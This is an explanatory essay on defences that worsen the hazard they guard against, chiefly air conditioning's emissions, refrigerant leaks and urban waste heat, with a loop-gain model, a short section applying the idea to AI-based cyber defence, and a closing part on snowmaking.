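# Defences that worsen the hazard they protect against, from air conditioning to AI

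## How protection can add to the danger, and how to measure it

A defence can worsen the hazard it protects against if running it adds to the cause of that hazard. For example, when a household runs an air conditioner in a heatwave on electricity from a coal-fired power station, the machine cools the bedroom, but the station burns more coal to run it. The coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet a little and makes later heatwaves slightly hotter for everyone, including this household. Snowmaking at ski resorts and desalination in dry cities are similar, because they ease an effect of climate change with energy that can add to it. Some defences against attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI) may also worsen the hazard, if they need ever more capable AI models and attackers then gain the same capabilities.

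The *hazard* is the danger that the defence protects against, which in the household's case is extreme heat. (The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, uses the word in much the same way, for an event or trend that may cause death, injury or damage.) The *driver* is what makes the hazard grow, here greenhouse gas emissions. *Mitigation* is action that reduces the driver, such as replacing the coal station with wind turbines. *Adaptation* is action that reduces the harm a hazard does without reducing its driver, such as using the air conditioner.

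Cooling one house causes very little warming. Suppose the air conditioner uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours over a summer and the power station emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide for each, which is about right for coal. That makes one tonne. *Quantifying the global climate feedback from energy-based adaptation* (Abajian, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the planet warms by 0.0022 °C for every billion tonnes of carbon emitted. This is about 0.0006 °C per billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it. One summer of cooling in one house therefore warms the world by about 0.6 trillionths of a degree. A billion such houses would add 0.0006 °C every summer, and the warming would accumulate.

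### Maladaptation

*Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) defines maladaptation as action "taken ostensibly to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change" that harms other systems, sectors or social groups, or leaves them more vulnerable. An air conditioner that breaks down on the hottest day has failed, which the paper treats as a separate matter. One that works perfectly can still be maladaptive because of the emissions from the power station that supplies it.

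Of the five routes to maladaptation that Barnett and O'Neill list, the one in which a defence worsens its own hazard is higher greenhouse gas emissions. Their example is the use of energy-intensive air conditioners in a heatwave. They argue that air conditioning meets today's need, but its emissions make it more likely that people will need still more adaptation later.

Barnett and O'Neill judge every item on their list "relative to alternatives", so an action that raises emissions counts as maladaptive only if it raises them compared with what would have been done instead. For an air conditioner, the verdict depends on what the household would have done without it. The machine raises emissions if the household would have sweated through the heatwave. It also raises them if the household would have fitted outside shutters and bought a fan, but in that case there was another way to keep cool.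 It lowers emissions if the household would have bought an old, inefficient machine second-hand. The condition also shaped the case that Barnett and O'Neill argued at length, a desalination plant near Melbourne whose backers promised new renewable power to match its demand. Barnett and O'Neill replied that if the city had found its water elsewhere, the same renewables could have cut existing emissions.

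It is less clear whose alternatives count. A tenant cannot fit shutters to the landlord's wall or close a power station, but a government can pay for shutters and order a closure. Barnett and O'Neill offer their criteria to policy makers, so the natural reading is that the alternatives are those open to whoever makes the decision. On that reading, buying an air conditioner may be a tenant's best available choice even if the city's cooling policy is maladaptive. Barnett and O'Neill also repeat a warning from Agrawal and Perrin (2009) against applying the label too quickly. Outsiders often class herders' migration during drought as maladaptive, although detailed studies show that it is a rational and long-established way of keeping a livelihood.

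The IPCC's 2001 report limited the term "maladaptation" to adaptation that increases vulnerability instead of reducing it. That definition fits a home air conditioner badly, because the machine does protect its owner. Scheraga and Grambsch (1998) required the damage from the adaptation to be as serious as the climate impact it avoids, which means weighing the two. Barnett and O'Neill's later emissions criterion requires only a comparison of emissions between options, so an adaptation can count as maladaptive even if it does far more good than harm.

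### Side effect, feedback and net harm

Much of the confusion about air conditioning comes from running three quantities together.

The *side effect* is everything a defence adds to the driver, whatever caused people to adopt the defence. For the household, it is the full tonne of carbon dioxide.

The *feedback* is the part of the side effect that comes from people defending themselves more because the hazard grew. Suppose the same family, with the same income, would have used 920 kilowatt-hours in a summer in the cooler climate of a few decades ago. Warming accounts for the other 80 kilowatt-hours, so the feedback is 80 kilograms. The remaining 920 kilograms come from the family having the money for an air conditioner and liking a cool bedroom.

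The *net harm* of a defence is the harm its side effect causes minus the harm the defence prevents. If it is negative, people are better off with the defence.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Air-Conditioning Use Intensifies Global Warming*, separated the side effect of air conditioning from the feedback for the whole world. They modelled cooling up to 2050 in a warming climate, then repeated the run with each region's need for cooling held at its 2010 level, so that only incomes, population and similar factors could change. The difference between the two runs is the feedback. In their middle scenario, air conditioning adds about 0.05 °C to global temperature by 2050, and only about 8.3 per cent of that, roughly 0.004 °C, comes from climate-driven demand. In the University of Birmingham's press release, *Air-con heat relief significantly worsens climate change*, Yuli Shan, one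 of the researchers, warns of an "arms race" in which defence against heat makes the heat worse. That description fits the 0.004 °C from the feedback. The 0.05 °C is the side effect, and the release attributes most of it to people becoming able to afford more cooling.

Both sources warm the planet equally. The distinction matters for prediction because only the feedback responds to the extra heat and can therefore build on itself.

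Neither figure gives the net harm, which needs the protection as well. Boston 25 News' *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly* (2026) covers a study of 30 million American death records, led by the Yale epidemiologist Kai Chen, which estimated that air conditioning saved nearly 58,000 lives in the United States between 2010 and 2020, or about 5,267 a year. The study also found a good deal of waste. More than half the cases that the researchers looked at could count as overuse, Chen said, and cooling beyond what people needed saved no further lives. Here the phrase "relative to alternatives" applies to a thermostat. Compared with no air conditioner, the machine saves lives. Compared with the same machine at 24 °C, a limit that many places treat as reasonable, an office so cold that people wear sweaters in July adds emissions and saves nobody. (Deaths are only one measure, of course.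 Sleep and the ability to work count too, and a death record cannot show them.)

### The loop gain

Estimating how far the feedback can build on itself requires the *loop gain*, g, which is the extra hazard caused by the defensive response to one unit of hazard. The gain is the product of three links.

- **Response:** extra defence per unit of hazard, for example kilowatt-hours of cooling per degree of warming.
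- **Footprint:** extra driver per unit of defence, for example tonnes of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.
- **Sensitivity:** extra hazard per unit of driver, for example degrees of warming per tonne.

g = response × footprint × sensitivity

g has no units, because kilowatt-hours per degree, tonnes per kilowatt-hour and degrees per tonne cancel when multiplied. If any link is zero, so is g. Sensitivity is the same wherever the carbon dioxide comes from, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. The footprint varies widely between countries. For example, Abajian and colleagues note that Canada's electricity sector emits 15 times as much carbon dioxide per unit of energy as Sweden's. The response depends heavily on income, since a family that cannot afford an air conditioner does not buy one however hot it gets.

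Now let H0 be the hazard as it would stand if nobody's defence responded to it. People respond to H0, and their response adds g × H0. They respond to that addition as well, which adds g × g × H0, and so on:

H = H0 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …)

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by g gives the same series without its leading 1, so gS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − g). The final hazard is

H = H0 / (1 − g)

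The series settles to this value when g lies between −1 and 1. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same formula for physical feedbacks in the climate, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. (His vocabulary differs: he calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the whole multiplier, 1/(1 − g).)

The table starts from a hazard of 1 and shows how the total develops.

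| Loop gain g | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 18.5 | no limit |

In the middle scenario of Zhang and colleagues, g is roughly 0.004 for air conditioning, which adds 0.004 °C of feedback to something like 1 °C of warming between 2010 and 2050. At that size the loop barely matters, and nearly all of the added warming comes in the first round. At 0.1, the later rounds turn a 10 per cent addition into 11 per cent. At 0.5, all the rounds together double the hazard, and half of the increase comes after the first round. Beyond that, the multiplier climbs increasingly fast. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts it from 2 to 2.5, but raising g from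 0.9 to 0.95 lifts it from 10 to 20.

A negative g means that the response to the hazard shrinks the driver. This could happen with climate, because warming also reduces the fuel people use for heating in winter. Abajian and colleagues, who counted heating and cooling together, found that the response lowers warming in 2099 from 4.27 °C to 4.15 °C in a high-emissions scenario, a g of about −0.03. They also checked how much the later rounds matter by letting the altered temperature change people's energy use year after year, and the 2099 figure changed by 0.8 per cent. Another group, using a different kind of model, found a positive g.

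When g = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, and when g is above 1, each round adds more. The formula doesn't apply in either case (at 1.1 it would give a hazard of −10). Roe points out that no real system can stay in this runaway state, because some process outside the model eventually takes over. For air conditioning, the limit might come when every room already has a unit. Roe also calls it a misconception that any positive feedback must run away, since the hazard settles when g is below 1.

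When several defences feed one hazard, their loop gains add but their multipliers do not, so the combined effect can be much larger than intuition suggests. In Roe's example, one feedback alone would multiply the response by 1.5 and another alone would multiply it by 2. Their loop gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so together they multiply the response by 6. The effect of several modest loops is therefore worth calculating jointly. Roe adds that gains with different baselines are not directly comparable. This applies to the two climate figures above, because the 0.004 covers only air conditioning, including refrigerant leaks, while the −0.03 covers nearly all energy use outside transport.

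### When a defence with a positive gain is worth having

A defence with a positive g makes the hazard larger but can still reduce total harm. Suppose harm rises in proportion to the hazard and the defence prevents a share p of that harm. Total harm is proportional to H0 without the defence and to (1 − p) × H0 / (1 − g) with it, so the defence reduces total harm whenever p is greater than g. If g is 0.1, a defence that prevents 60 per cent of the harm reduces total harm by 56 per cent. If g is 0.5, the same defence reduces it by only 20 per cent, and one that prevents 40 per cent leaves people worse off than no defence.

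That calculation assumes that everyone has the defence. Suppose instead that one person in ten has it, that it prevents 80 per cent of the harm to its owner, and that those owners alone produce a g of 0.1. Each owner's harm falls to 22 per cent of what it was, while everyone else's rises by 11 per cent. Average harm across the population rises by about 2 per cent, even though every owner is better off.

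The rule p > g also leaves out the part of the side effect that is not feedback. Air conditioning adds 0.05 °C to a warming of about 1 °C, so to break even it must prevent closer to 5 per cent of the harm than 0.4 per cent. Even 5 per cent is too low, because the warming also brings floods and failed harvests, which air conditioning does not protect against, and because heat deaths tend to rise faster than the temperature. A defence can also pass the test easily and still be maladaptive in Barnett and O'Neill's sense, if a cleaner one would have protected people equally well.

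### The same links for AI

For AI, the hazard is AI-assisted attacks, such as break-ins by people who use a model to find weak points in a hospital's software. The driver is *capability diffusion*, the spread of an AI capability from its first developers to many users, including malicious ones. The defence might be an AI system that finds the same weak points first, so the hospital can repair them. If this defence works only with a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date), each improvement in the attackers' tools gives the hospital a reason to pay for a better model.

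The response is then how much more of this defence organisations take up when attacks increase, and how much of it needs more capable models. The footprint is how much further, or how much sooner, capabilities spread because of that defence. The sensitivity is how much more damage attackers do as a result. The product of the three is a loop gain with the same meaning as before. A gain of 0.004 would be negligible, 0.5 would double the hazard, and 1 would mean that defenders were strengthening attackers as fast as they protected themselves.

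The distinction between side effect and feedback also applies to AI. Companies build more capable models to sell for office work and programming too, just as the family wanted a cool bedroom anyway. Only development that happens because attacks grew is part of the feedback loop. The defenders' footprint depends on what would have happened without them. If a model would have arrived six months later without their money, their footprint is those six months.

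The AI links will be harder to measure than those involving carbon emissions. Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in a year does nearly the same damage, but the spread of AI capabilities has no comparable unit, and it saturates. Once anyone can download a model, another hospital using it spreads its capabilities no further, whereas the first defender whose needs prompt developers to create a new capability may contribute a great deal to its spread. The footprint of an AI defence therefore has to be worked out separately for each capability.

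## Air conditioning: electricity, refrigerants and waste heat

An air conditioner protects people from heat but makes it hotter outside. The power station that runs it emits carbon dioxide, its refrigerant can leak, and its outdoor unit blows warm air into the street. The carbon dioxide and leaked refrigerant warm the planet over decades, while the warm air heats one neighbourhood, often on the same night.

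### Lives saved

The Lancet Countdown is a yearly assessment of climate change and health by an international group of researchers. In the 2026 edition, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA's young and old at greater risk* (2026), they link heat to an average of 540,800 deaths a year worldwide between 2016 and 2023, and to a record 710,000 in 2023. They attribute 68 per cent of the average toll, about 369,900 deaths a year, to human-caused climate change. Heat deaths also rise as the number of older people grows. Romanello, Walawender and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change*, found that heat deaths among people over 65 had risen by 167 per cent since the 1990s, and would have risen by 65 per cent without any rise in temperature.

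Those deaths happened in a world that already had air conditioning. The 2025 edition of the Lancet Countdown estimated that air conditioning potentially saves 114,000 lives a year, as reported in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Cooling for health*. Adding this to the 540,800 suggests that about 655,000 people a year would die of heat without air conditioning, which prevents roughly 17 per cent of those deaths. This sum is rough because the two figures come from different editions and may not cover the same years. The share is low partly because few people have air conditioning. *Inequalities in global residential cooling energy use to 2050* (Falchetta, De Cian and colleagues, 2024) puts household ownership at 27 per cent worldwide.

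In the United States, where about nine homes in ten have air conditioning, the protection is much greater. Kai Chen's team at Yale estimates that household air conditioning prevents 5,267 deaths a year, or 57 per cent of the heat deaths that would otherwise occur, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Air conditioning cuts heat-related deaths by more than half*. About 4,000 a year still occur. The team estimated how much households in each county used their air conditioners, whereas earlier researchers had mostly counted who owned one. It then compared how sharply deaths rose with temperature in counties with low and high use. At a temperature that only one day in twenty exceeds, heat raised the odds of dying by 2.2 per cent in counties with low use and by 0.8 per cent in counties with middling use. On the very hottest days, the risk rose again even in counties with high use.

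Comparing counties can mislead, since places that use more air conditioning may also have richer residents or better hospitals. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, avoided some of this problem by following American states through the twentieth century. They found that the number of deaths caused by a day with an average temperature above 80 °F (about 27 °C) fell by 75 per cent over the century, with almost all of the fall coming after 1960, when air conditioning spread through homes. They also tested electrification and access to doctors as explanations, and concluded that home air conditioning accounted for essentially all of the fall. The two methods have different weaknesses, and by both estimates cooling prevents more than half of heat deaths in a country where most people can use it.

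For heat deaths, even the worldwide figure of 17 per cent is well above the break-even share of somewhat over 5 per cent.

### Electricity

An air conditioner moves heat from indoors to outdoors. A fluid called a refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates in a coil inside the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which releases the heat as it condenses in a second coil outdoors. The compressor needs electricity, and a typical machine moves about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses.

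Byers, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible emulation of the climate warming cooling feedback*, calculate the electricity that a region uses for cooling from five quantities:

E = A × F × e × f / η

- A is access, the share of buildings that have air conditioning.
- F is the total floorspace.
- e is the need, the heat that a machine must remove from each square metre in a year to hold the room at a chosen temperature.
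- f is the share of the day for which people run the machine.
- η is the efficiency, the units of heat moved per unit of electricity.

A hypothetical town has a million square metres of floor, and 40 per cent of its buildings have air conditioning. The cooling need is 60 kilowatt-hours per square metre, people run their machines for half the day, and η is 3. The town's air conditioning then uses 4 million kilowatt-hours a year. Its emissions are that figure multiplied by the carbon intensity of the grid. *Air-conditioning adoption and electricity demand highlight climate change mitigation–adaptation tradeoffs* (Colelli, Sue Wing and De Cian, 2023) gives an intensity of 270 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in Europe and 775 grams in India, so the town would emit 1,080 tonnes a year on the European grid and 3,100 tonnes on the Indian one.

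Byers and colleagues estimated e with a model of how buildings heat up, which they ran for five climate models and three levels of emissions. In each region, the need for cooling rose almost in a straight line with cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. They used this relationship to calculate the extra cooling needed under the emissions path from a model of the world's energy system. They then added the electricity for that cooling to the energy model's demand and repeated the process until the numbers agreed.

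The table shows their results for homes, converted to terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). The figure for 2020 is about 670 terawatt-hours. "Extra" means the increase over a world whose climate stays as it was around 2015 to 2020.

| Scenario | 2050 | Extra from warming | 2100 | Extra from warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further warming | 1,560 | – | 2,530 | – |
| Warming limited to 1.5 °C | 1,680 | 8% | 2,580 | 1% |
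| Warming limited to 2 °C | 1,780 | 13% | 2,920 | 15% |
| Current policies (3.3 °C by 2100) | 1,860 | 19% | 3,860 | 52% |

Under current policies, electricity use for home cooling is projected to grow by about 1,190 terawatt-hours between 2020 and 2050, with warming accounting for only about 300. By 2100, warming increases use by about half compared with a world without warming. This estimate depends heavily on how strongly the climate responds to emissions. At the 95th percentile of the climate models, warming adds more than twice as much demand as in the middle case.

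Warming raises cooling demand proportionally more in cool regions. By 2050, under current policies, it adds 33 per cent in western Europe and 13 per cent in South Asia. The usual measure of the need for cooling, *cooling degree days*, shows why. It is the sum over a year of the degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds a threshold such as 18 °C. If a place has 100 days above the threshold and every day becomes one degree hotter, it gains at least 100 cooling degree days. That is a large proportional increase for a city that had 300 and a small one for a city that had 3,000.

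In Byers and colleagues' equation, warming acts only through e. The share of buildings with air conditioning comes from a separate projection that is the same in every warming scenario. But a run of hot summers also leads people to buy air conditioners. Colelli and colleagues measured both responses, using data on ownership in 47 European countries and Indian states and on how daily electricity demand changes with temperature. They then projected demand around 2050 in a high-warming scenario. The table splits the added demand by cause, in terawatt-hours a year, and excludes the much larger growth in general electricity use that comes with higher incomes.

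| Cause of the added demand | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter weather, with today's appliances | −0.5 | 40.2 |
| New machines bought because of higher incomes | 8.8 | 110.4 |
| New machines bought because of hotter weather | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Interactions between these causes | 4.3 | 12.8 |

Europeans can already afford air conditioners but mostly have not needed them, so the share of homes with one rises from 19 to 41 per cent as the weather warms. Many Indians already live with extreme heat but cannot afford a machine, so ownership there rises from 10 to 40 per cent as people grow richer. The feedback from hotter weather alone accounts for about 60 per cent of a small increase in demand in Europe and about 27 per cent of a large one in India. Europe's first entry is slightly negative because milder winters save about as much electricity as hotter summers use. Colelli and colleagues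 estimate that on today's grids the growth in air conditioning would add about 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 120 million of them in India.

They also compared the emissions with the relief that cooling brings. They measured relief in person degree-days, which count the exposure to heat above 24 °C of people without air conditioning at home. Avoiding one person degree-day takes 0.53 kilowatt-hours in Europe and 0.1 in India. The gap in emissions is narrower, at 0.16 kilograms of carbon dioxide in Europe and 0.09 in India, because India burns more coal. Expanding cooling in India would still give more protection per tonne emitted.

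The climate effect of the electricity used for air conditioning depends on how much carbon dioxide power stations emit per unit of electricity. In Byers and colleagues' scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C, power stations emit almost nothing by the end of the century, so the extra cooling adds almost no carbon dioxide, even though people use more electricity.

### Refrigerants

Air conditioners also warm the climate by leaking refrigerant, which escapes through worn joints, during careless repairs and when somebody scraps a machine without draining it. Most modern refrigerants are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. A gas's *global warming potential* is the warming that a tonne of it causes over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's latest figures are about 1,500 for HFC-134a, common in cars and large cooling plants,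 and about 770 for HFC-32, common in newer home units.

Suppose a home air conditioner holds a kilogram of HFC-32, uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for ten years, and leaks all its refrigerant over that time. The leak is equivalent to 0.77 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Generating the electricity from coal emits about 10 tonnes over the ten years, so the leak is a small part of the total. On a very clean grid, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity emits only half a tonne, and the leak is the larger part. A cleaner grid does not reduce leaks, which depend on the number of machines and how well people maintain them.

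Zhang and colleagues project the same shift worldwide, with leaks becoming the largest source of emissions from air conditioning by 2050, at up to 60 per cent of the total. In their lowest-emission scenario, carbon dioxide from cooling falls to about a quarter below its 2010 level by 2050, both in homes and in commercial buildings. Emissions of the other gases, nearly all of them refrigerants, grow by roughly 3 to 7 per cent a year across the scenarios. The United States has largely moved to refrigerants with lower warming potential, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of its reductions in the low-emission scenarios. In China, where demand is growing fast and manufacturers mostly use gases with higher warming potential, the choice of gas pushes these emissions up sharply even in the lowest-emission scenario.

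The refrigerants HFC-32 and HFC-134a stay in the air for about five and fourteen years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide from a power station remains for centuries. If leaks stopped, most of the warming from past leaks would fade within a few decades. But the number of machines is rising, so new leaks add gas faster than the old gas breaks down.

### The warming from electricity and leaks together

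Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of emission in a chain of models. They used daily temperature and humidity from 25 climate models to calculate a "heat index", which reflects how hot the air feels. From this they counted cooling degree days above 18 °C in 32 regions of the world, weighted by where people live. They entered the counts into GCAM, a model of the world economy and energy system, to estimate how much cooling people would buy at their projected incomes and how much power stations and refrigerant leaks would emit. Finally they ran MAGICC, a simplified climate model that the IPCC also uses, once with a standard path of emissions and once with the emissions from air conditioning added. The difference in temperature between the two runs is the warming from air conditioning.

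In the middle scenario, cooling degree days rise by 25 per cent between 2010 and 2050, although individual climate models range from a fall of 5 per cent to a doubling. Air conditioning uses about 4,500 terawatt-hours in 2050, more than twice as much as in 2010. Its annual emissions rise from 1.3 to 3.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and total 113.3 billion tonnes over the forty years. The resulting warming is 0.045 °C before rounding, with a range of 0.03 to 0.07 °C.

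Multiplying emissions by the warming expected per tonne gives a check on that figure. The IPCC's best estimate is that the planet warms by about 0.00045 °C per billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 113.3 billion tonnes would warm it by 0.051 °C. The higher sensitivity that Abajian and colleagues used, about 0.0006 °C, gives 0.07 °C. The MAGICC result is near the lower value, which is plausible because some of the refrigerant that leaked early in the period would have left the atmosphere by 2050.

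The feedback in the middle scenario is 8.3 per cent of 0.045 °C, or 0.0037 °C. Dividing this by the warming that people were responding to gives a loop gain of about 0.004. That warming is about 1.0 °C, since the IPCC puts the middle scenario at about 2.0 °C above pre-industrial levels around 2050, against about 1.0 °C in 2010. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest scenarios.

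| Scenario | Emissions from air conditioning, 2010–2050 (billion tonnes) | Warming it causes by 2050 | Feedback part | Total warming 2010–2050 | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions | 73 | 0.03 °C | 0.001 °C | about 0.6 °C | 0.002 |
| Middle | 113 | 0.05 °C | 0.004 °C | about 1.0 °C | 0.004 |
| Highest emissions | 181 | 0.07 °C | about 0.01 °C | about 1.4 °C | 0.007 |

The gain is several times higher in the highest scenario than in the lowest, mainly because generating each kilowatt-hour emits more carbon dioxide, but it is under 0.01 in every scenario.

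Zhang and colleagues think their results are probably too low, partly because they did not account for warming from air conditioning increasing the demand for cooling. At a gain of 0.004, that omission hardly matters, but others could matter more. They left out fans, which can replace some air conditioning, and assumed that people everywhere will always want cooling above 18 °C, although people may get used to warmer rooms.

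It is safer to read the 0.05 °C as the part of expected warming caused by air conditioning than as warming on top of the usual climate projections. The standard emission paths already include energy use in buildings, so the path to which Zhang and colleagues added emissions from air conditioning already contained some of them.

The United Nations expects emissions from air conditioning to rise from 4.5 billion to 7.2 billion tonnes a year over the next 25 years or so, according to the Associated Press report on the Yale study. That is nearly twice the 3.8 billion tonnes that Zhang and colleagues expect in 2050. The UN Environment Programme usually counts refrigeration together with air conditioning, which probably explains much of the gap. Even if emissions over the whole period were twice as large and the feedback grew in proportion, the gain would still be under 0.01 in the middle scenario.

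### Who will have cooling

The gain is small partly because many people most exposed to heat cannot respond to it. Falchetta and colleagues used surveys of 673,215 households in many countries to project who will own an air conditioner and how much they will use it. They expect the share of households with one to rise from 27 per cent to 41 per cent by mid-century (33 to 48 per cent across their scenarios), and the electricity used for home cooling to rise from 1,220 to 1,940 terawatt-hours a year. Up to 4 billion people may still have no air conditioning in 2050.

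Falchetta and colleagues' figure for 2050 is close to the 1,860 terawatt-hours that Byers and colleagues project under current policies, but the two groups disagree more about the present. Byers and colleagues start from about 670 terawatt-hours in 2020, slightly more than half of the other group's starting figure, so they project much faster growth. Most countries don't meter home cooling separately, and a gap that large in the starting point is a reason for some caution about any growth figure.

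Zhang and colleagues project that in 2050 the richest tenth of the world's people will use about six times as much cooling energy as the poorest tenth. Because many rich countries are cool, the gap is wider when measured per cooling degree day, at about twentyfold. The researchers expect Canada and South Korea to have similar incomes and populations in 2050, but Canada to have only about 14 per cent as many air conditioners because its summers are milder.

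Giving more people air conditioning would add to emissions. Byers and colleagues estimate that if everyone who needs it had it by 2050, the world's homes would use 92 per cent more electricity for cooling than in their default projection for that year, and homes in sub-Saharan Africa would use 333 per cent more. In the lowest-emission scenario of Zhang and colleagues, raising incomes in the poorest regions to the average of middle-income regions adds 0.003 °C of warming by 2050 through extra air conditioning. Raising every region to the highest income in the scenario adds 0.05 °C. Giving the poorest people a basic level of protection would therefore cause only a small part of the potential warming.

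Some people who own an air conditioner cannot afford to run it. More than a quarter of American households report difficulty paying for energy, according to The Brighter Side of News. Lily Riahi of the UN Environment Programme told reporters that many families had to choose between buying medicine and running their air conditioner during the 2026 heatwaves.

### Waste heat

An air conditioner's outdoor unit gives off the heat taken from the room plus the heat from the electricity that drove the machine. With an efficiency of 3, a kilowatt-hour of electricity removes three kilowatt-hours of heat from the room and sends four into the street. Much of the heat removed from the room had come in from the street through the walls and windows, so over a whole day the city gains roughly the one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Air conditioning also puts heat outside at once, whereas in a building without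 it the walls and furniture absorb heat and release it slowly.

Air conditioners run hardest in the afternoon, but their heat warms the street mostly at night. During the day the sun heats the ground, warm air rises, and the air mixes through a layer that may be 1,500 metres deep. After sunset the ground cools, the mixing weakens, and the layer next to the ground may be only 150 metres deep, so the same amount of heat warms a tenth as much air.

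Suppose a district's air conditioners give off 20 watts per square metre of ground for eight hours during the day and 10 watts for eight hours at night. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules. By day, 576 kilojoules go into the 1,500 cubic metres of air above each square metre and warm it by about 0.3 °C. At night, half as much heat goes into only 150 cubic metres and warms it by about 1.6 °C. Wind carries some of the heat away, so the actual warming is lower, but waste heat still warms the air more at night.

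De Munck, Pigeon and colleagues (2013), in *How much can air conditioning increase air temperatures for a city like Paris, France?*, combined a weather model with a model of how streets and buildings exchange heat to simulate Paris without air conditioning and with several kinds of it. In the simulation, the cooling systems in use at the time raised street temperatures by 0.5 °C, with a larger effect at night than by day. Some of those systems evaporate water or use the river Seine, so part of their heat never warms the street air directly. If every system had blown out dry, hot air instead, the increase would have been 1 °C, and if the waste heat had also doubled, it would have been 2 °C. A third of the rise from 0.5 to 2 °C therefore comes from the change in the type of machine, which a city can influence separately, and two-thirds from the extra waste heat.

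*Anthropogenic heating of the urban environment due to air conditioning* (Salamanca, Georgescu and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar simulation of ten days of extreme heat in Phoenix, Arizona. The air conditioners gave off most heat during the day, when it had almost no effect on the air temperature near the ground, but at night they warmed parts of the city by 1 to 1.5 °C. The simulation matched readings from local weather stations better when it included waste heat, which is some evidence that the effect is real. Measuring the effect directly is difficult because it would require observing the same city in the same weather with its air conditioners on and off.

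Warm nights affect health because people need to cool down and sleep after a hot day. South Africans lost an estimated 32.6 hours of sleep a year to high night-time temperatures between 2021 and 2025, according to the Mail & Guardian, although that figure covers hot nights from every cause.

The global projections leave out this local heat. Byers and colleagues note that climate models do not capture the urban heat island, the extra warmth of cities over the countryside, which can reach 2 to 6 °C on the hottest days. (Waste heat is one cause, along with dark roofs, a lack of trees and buildings that block the wind.) Air conditioners in cities therefore run in hotter air and use more electricity than the projections show.

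### The local loop and the global loop

Waste heat creates its own feedback loop, because air conditioners work harder when the street outside is warmer. The 0.5 °C of warming in Paris is the side effect of all the cooling in the city. Data from Colelli and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the feedback. Across Europe and India, a day with a maximum between 24 and 27 °C raises peak electricity demand by about 10 per cent above its minimum, and a day above 33 °C raises it by about 25 per cent. If those days are about nine degrees apart, each degree adds about 1.7 percentage points, which is about 7 per cent of the heat-related electricity use on a very hot day.

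If the waste heat in Paris grows by 7 per cent for each degree of outside warming, the level of cooling that De Munck and colleagues simulated would add 7 per cent of 0.5 °C, a gain of 0.035. With twice the waste heat, all of it dry, the gain would be 7 per cent of 2 °C, or 0.14, which would turn one degree of extra heat on a summer night into about 1.16 °C. These numbers are rough because they apply daytime demand to a mostly night-time effect and hold the number of machines fixed, although people buy more of them in a hot summer. Even so, the local gain appears to be about ten times the global one, and could be more than thirty times if Paris adopted air conditioning on the scale of the last scenario.

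The two loops also differ in speed and in how long they last. Waste heat reaches the street within minutes and disperses within hours or days of the machines being switched off, so it doesn't build up from one summer to the next. Carbon dioxide from the power station has a tiny effect in any one year, but it adds to the effect of every earlier year. If a city replaced its dry cooling systems, its nights would be cooler the next summer. Cleaning up a country's grid would prevent further warming from the electricity used for cooling, but the warming from past electricity would remain.

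The carbon dioxide and waste heat from an air conditioner also affect different people. The carbon dioxide from a machine in Phoenix spreads through the whole atmosphere, so its owner bears almost none of the resulting harm. The waste heat stays in the neighbourhood, where it warms the owner's walls a little and the bedrooms of neighbours without air conditioning much more. Those neighbours have hotter nights, and the usual way to protect themselves is to buy an air conditioner, which adds to the heat for people still without one.

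## Snowmaking: energy, water and the temperature limit

Ski resorts defend against warm winters with snow guns, which spray water into the air, where it freezes and falls as snow. Snow guns run on electricity, as air conditioners do, but they also need cold air. They therefore fail once the winter is warm enough, whereas an air conditioner still works in a severe heatwave.

### How a snow gun works

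A common type of snow gun looks like a large fan in a barrel. Nozzles around the rim spray fine droplets, and the fan throws them far enough that they spend several seconds in the air. Small droplets of clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, so separate nozzles mix a little water with compressed air. The air cools sharply as it expands and freezes this water into tiny ice crystals, which make the other droplets freeze on contact.

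To freeze, a droplet must lose heat, which it does by warming the cold air around it and by evaporating slightly. In dry air, evaporation can make it colder than the air itself. The lowest temperature it can reach this way is the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in a breeze. This equals the air temperature in fog, but is about −3 °C when the air is at 0 °C and 50 per cent humidity. Resorts usually need a wet-bulb temperature of −2 °C or lower, so a snow gun can work at 2 °C in very dry air but not at −1 °C in fog.

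A freezing droplet loses heat roughly in proportion to how far the wet-bulb temperature is below zero, so it freezes about four times as fast at −8 °C as at −2 °C. Because its time in the air hardly changes, the operator has to turn down the water on a mild night to keep slush off the piste. The fan and compressor still draw almost the same power, so each cubic metre of snow takes more energy to make.

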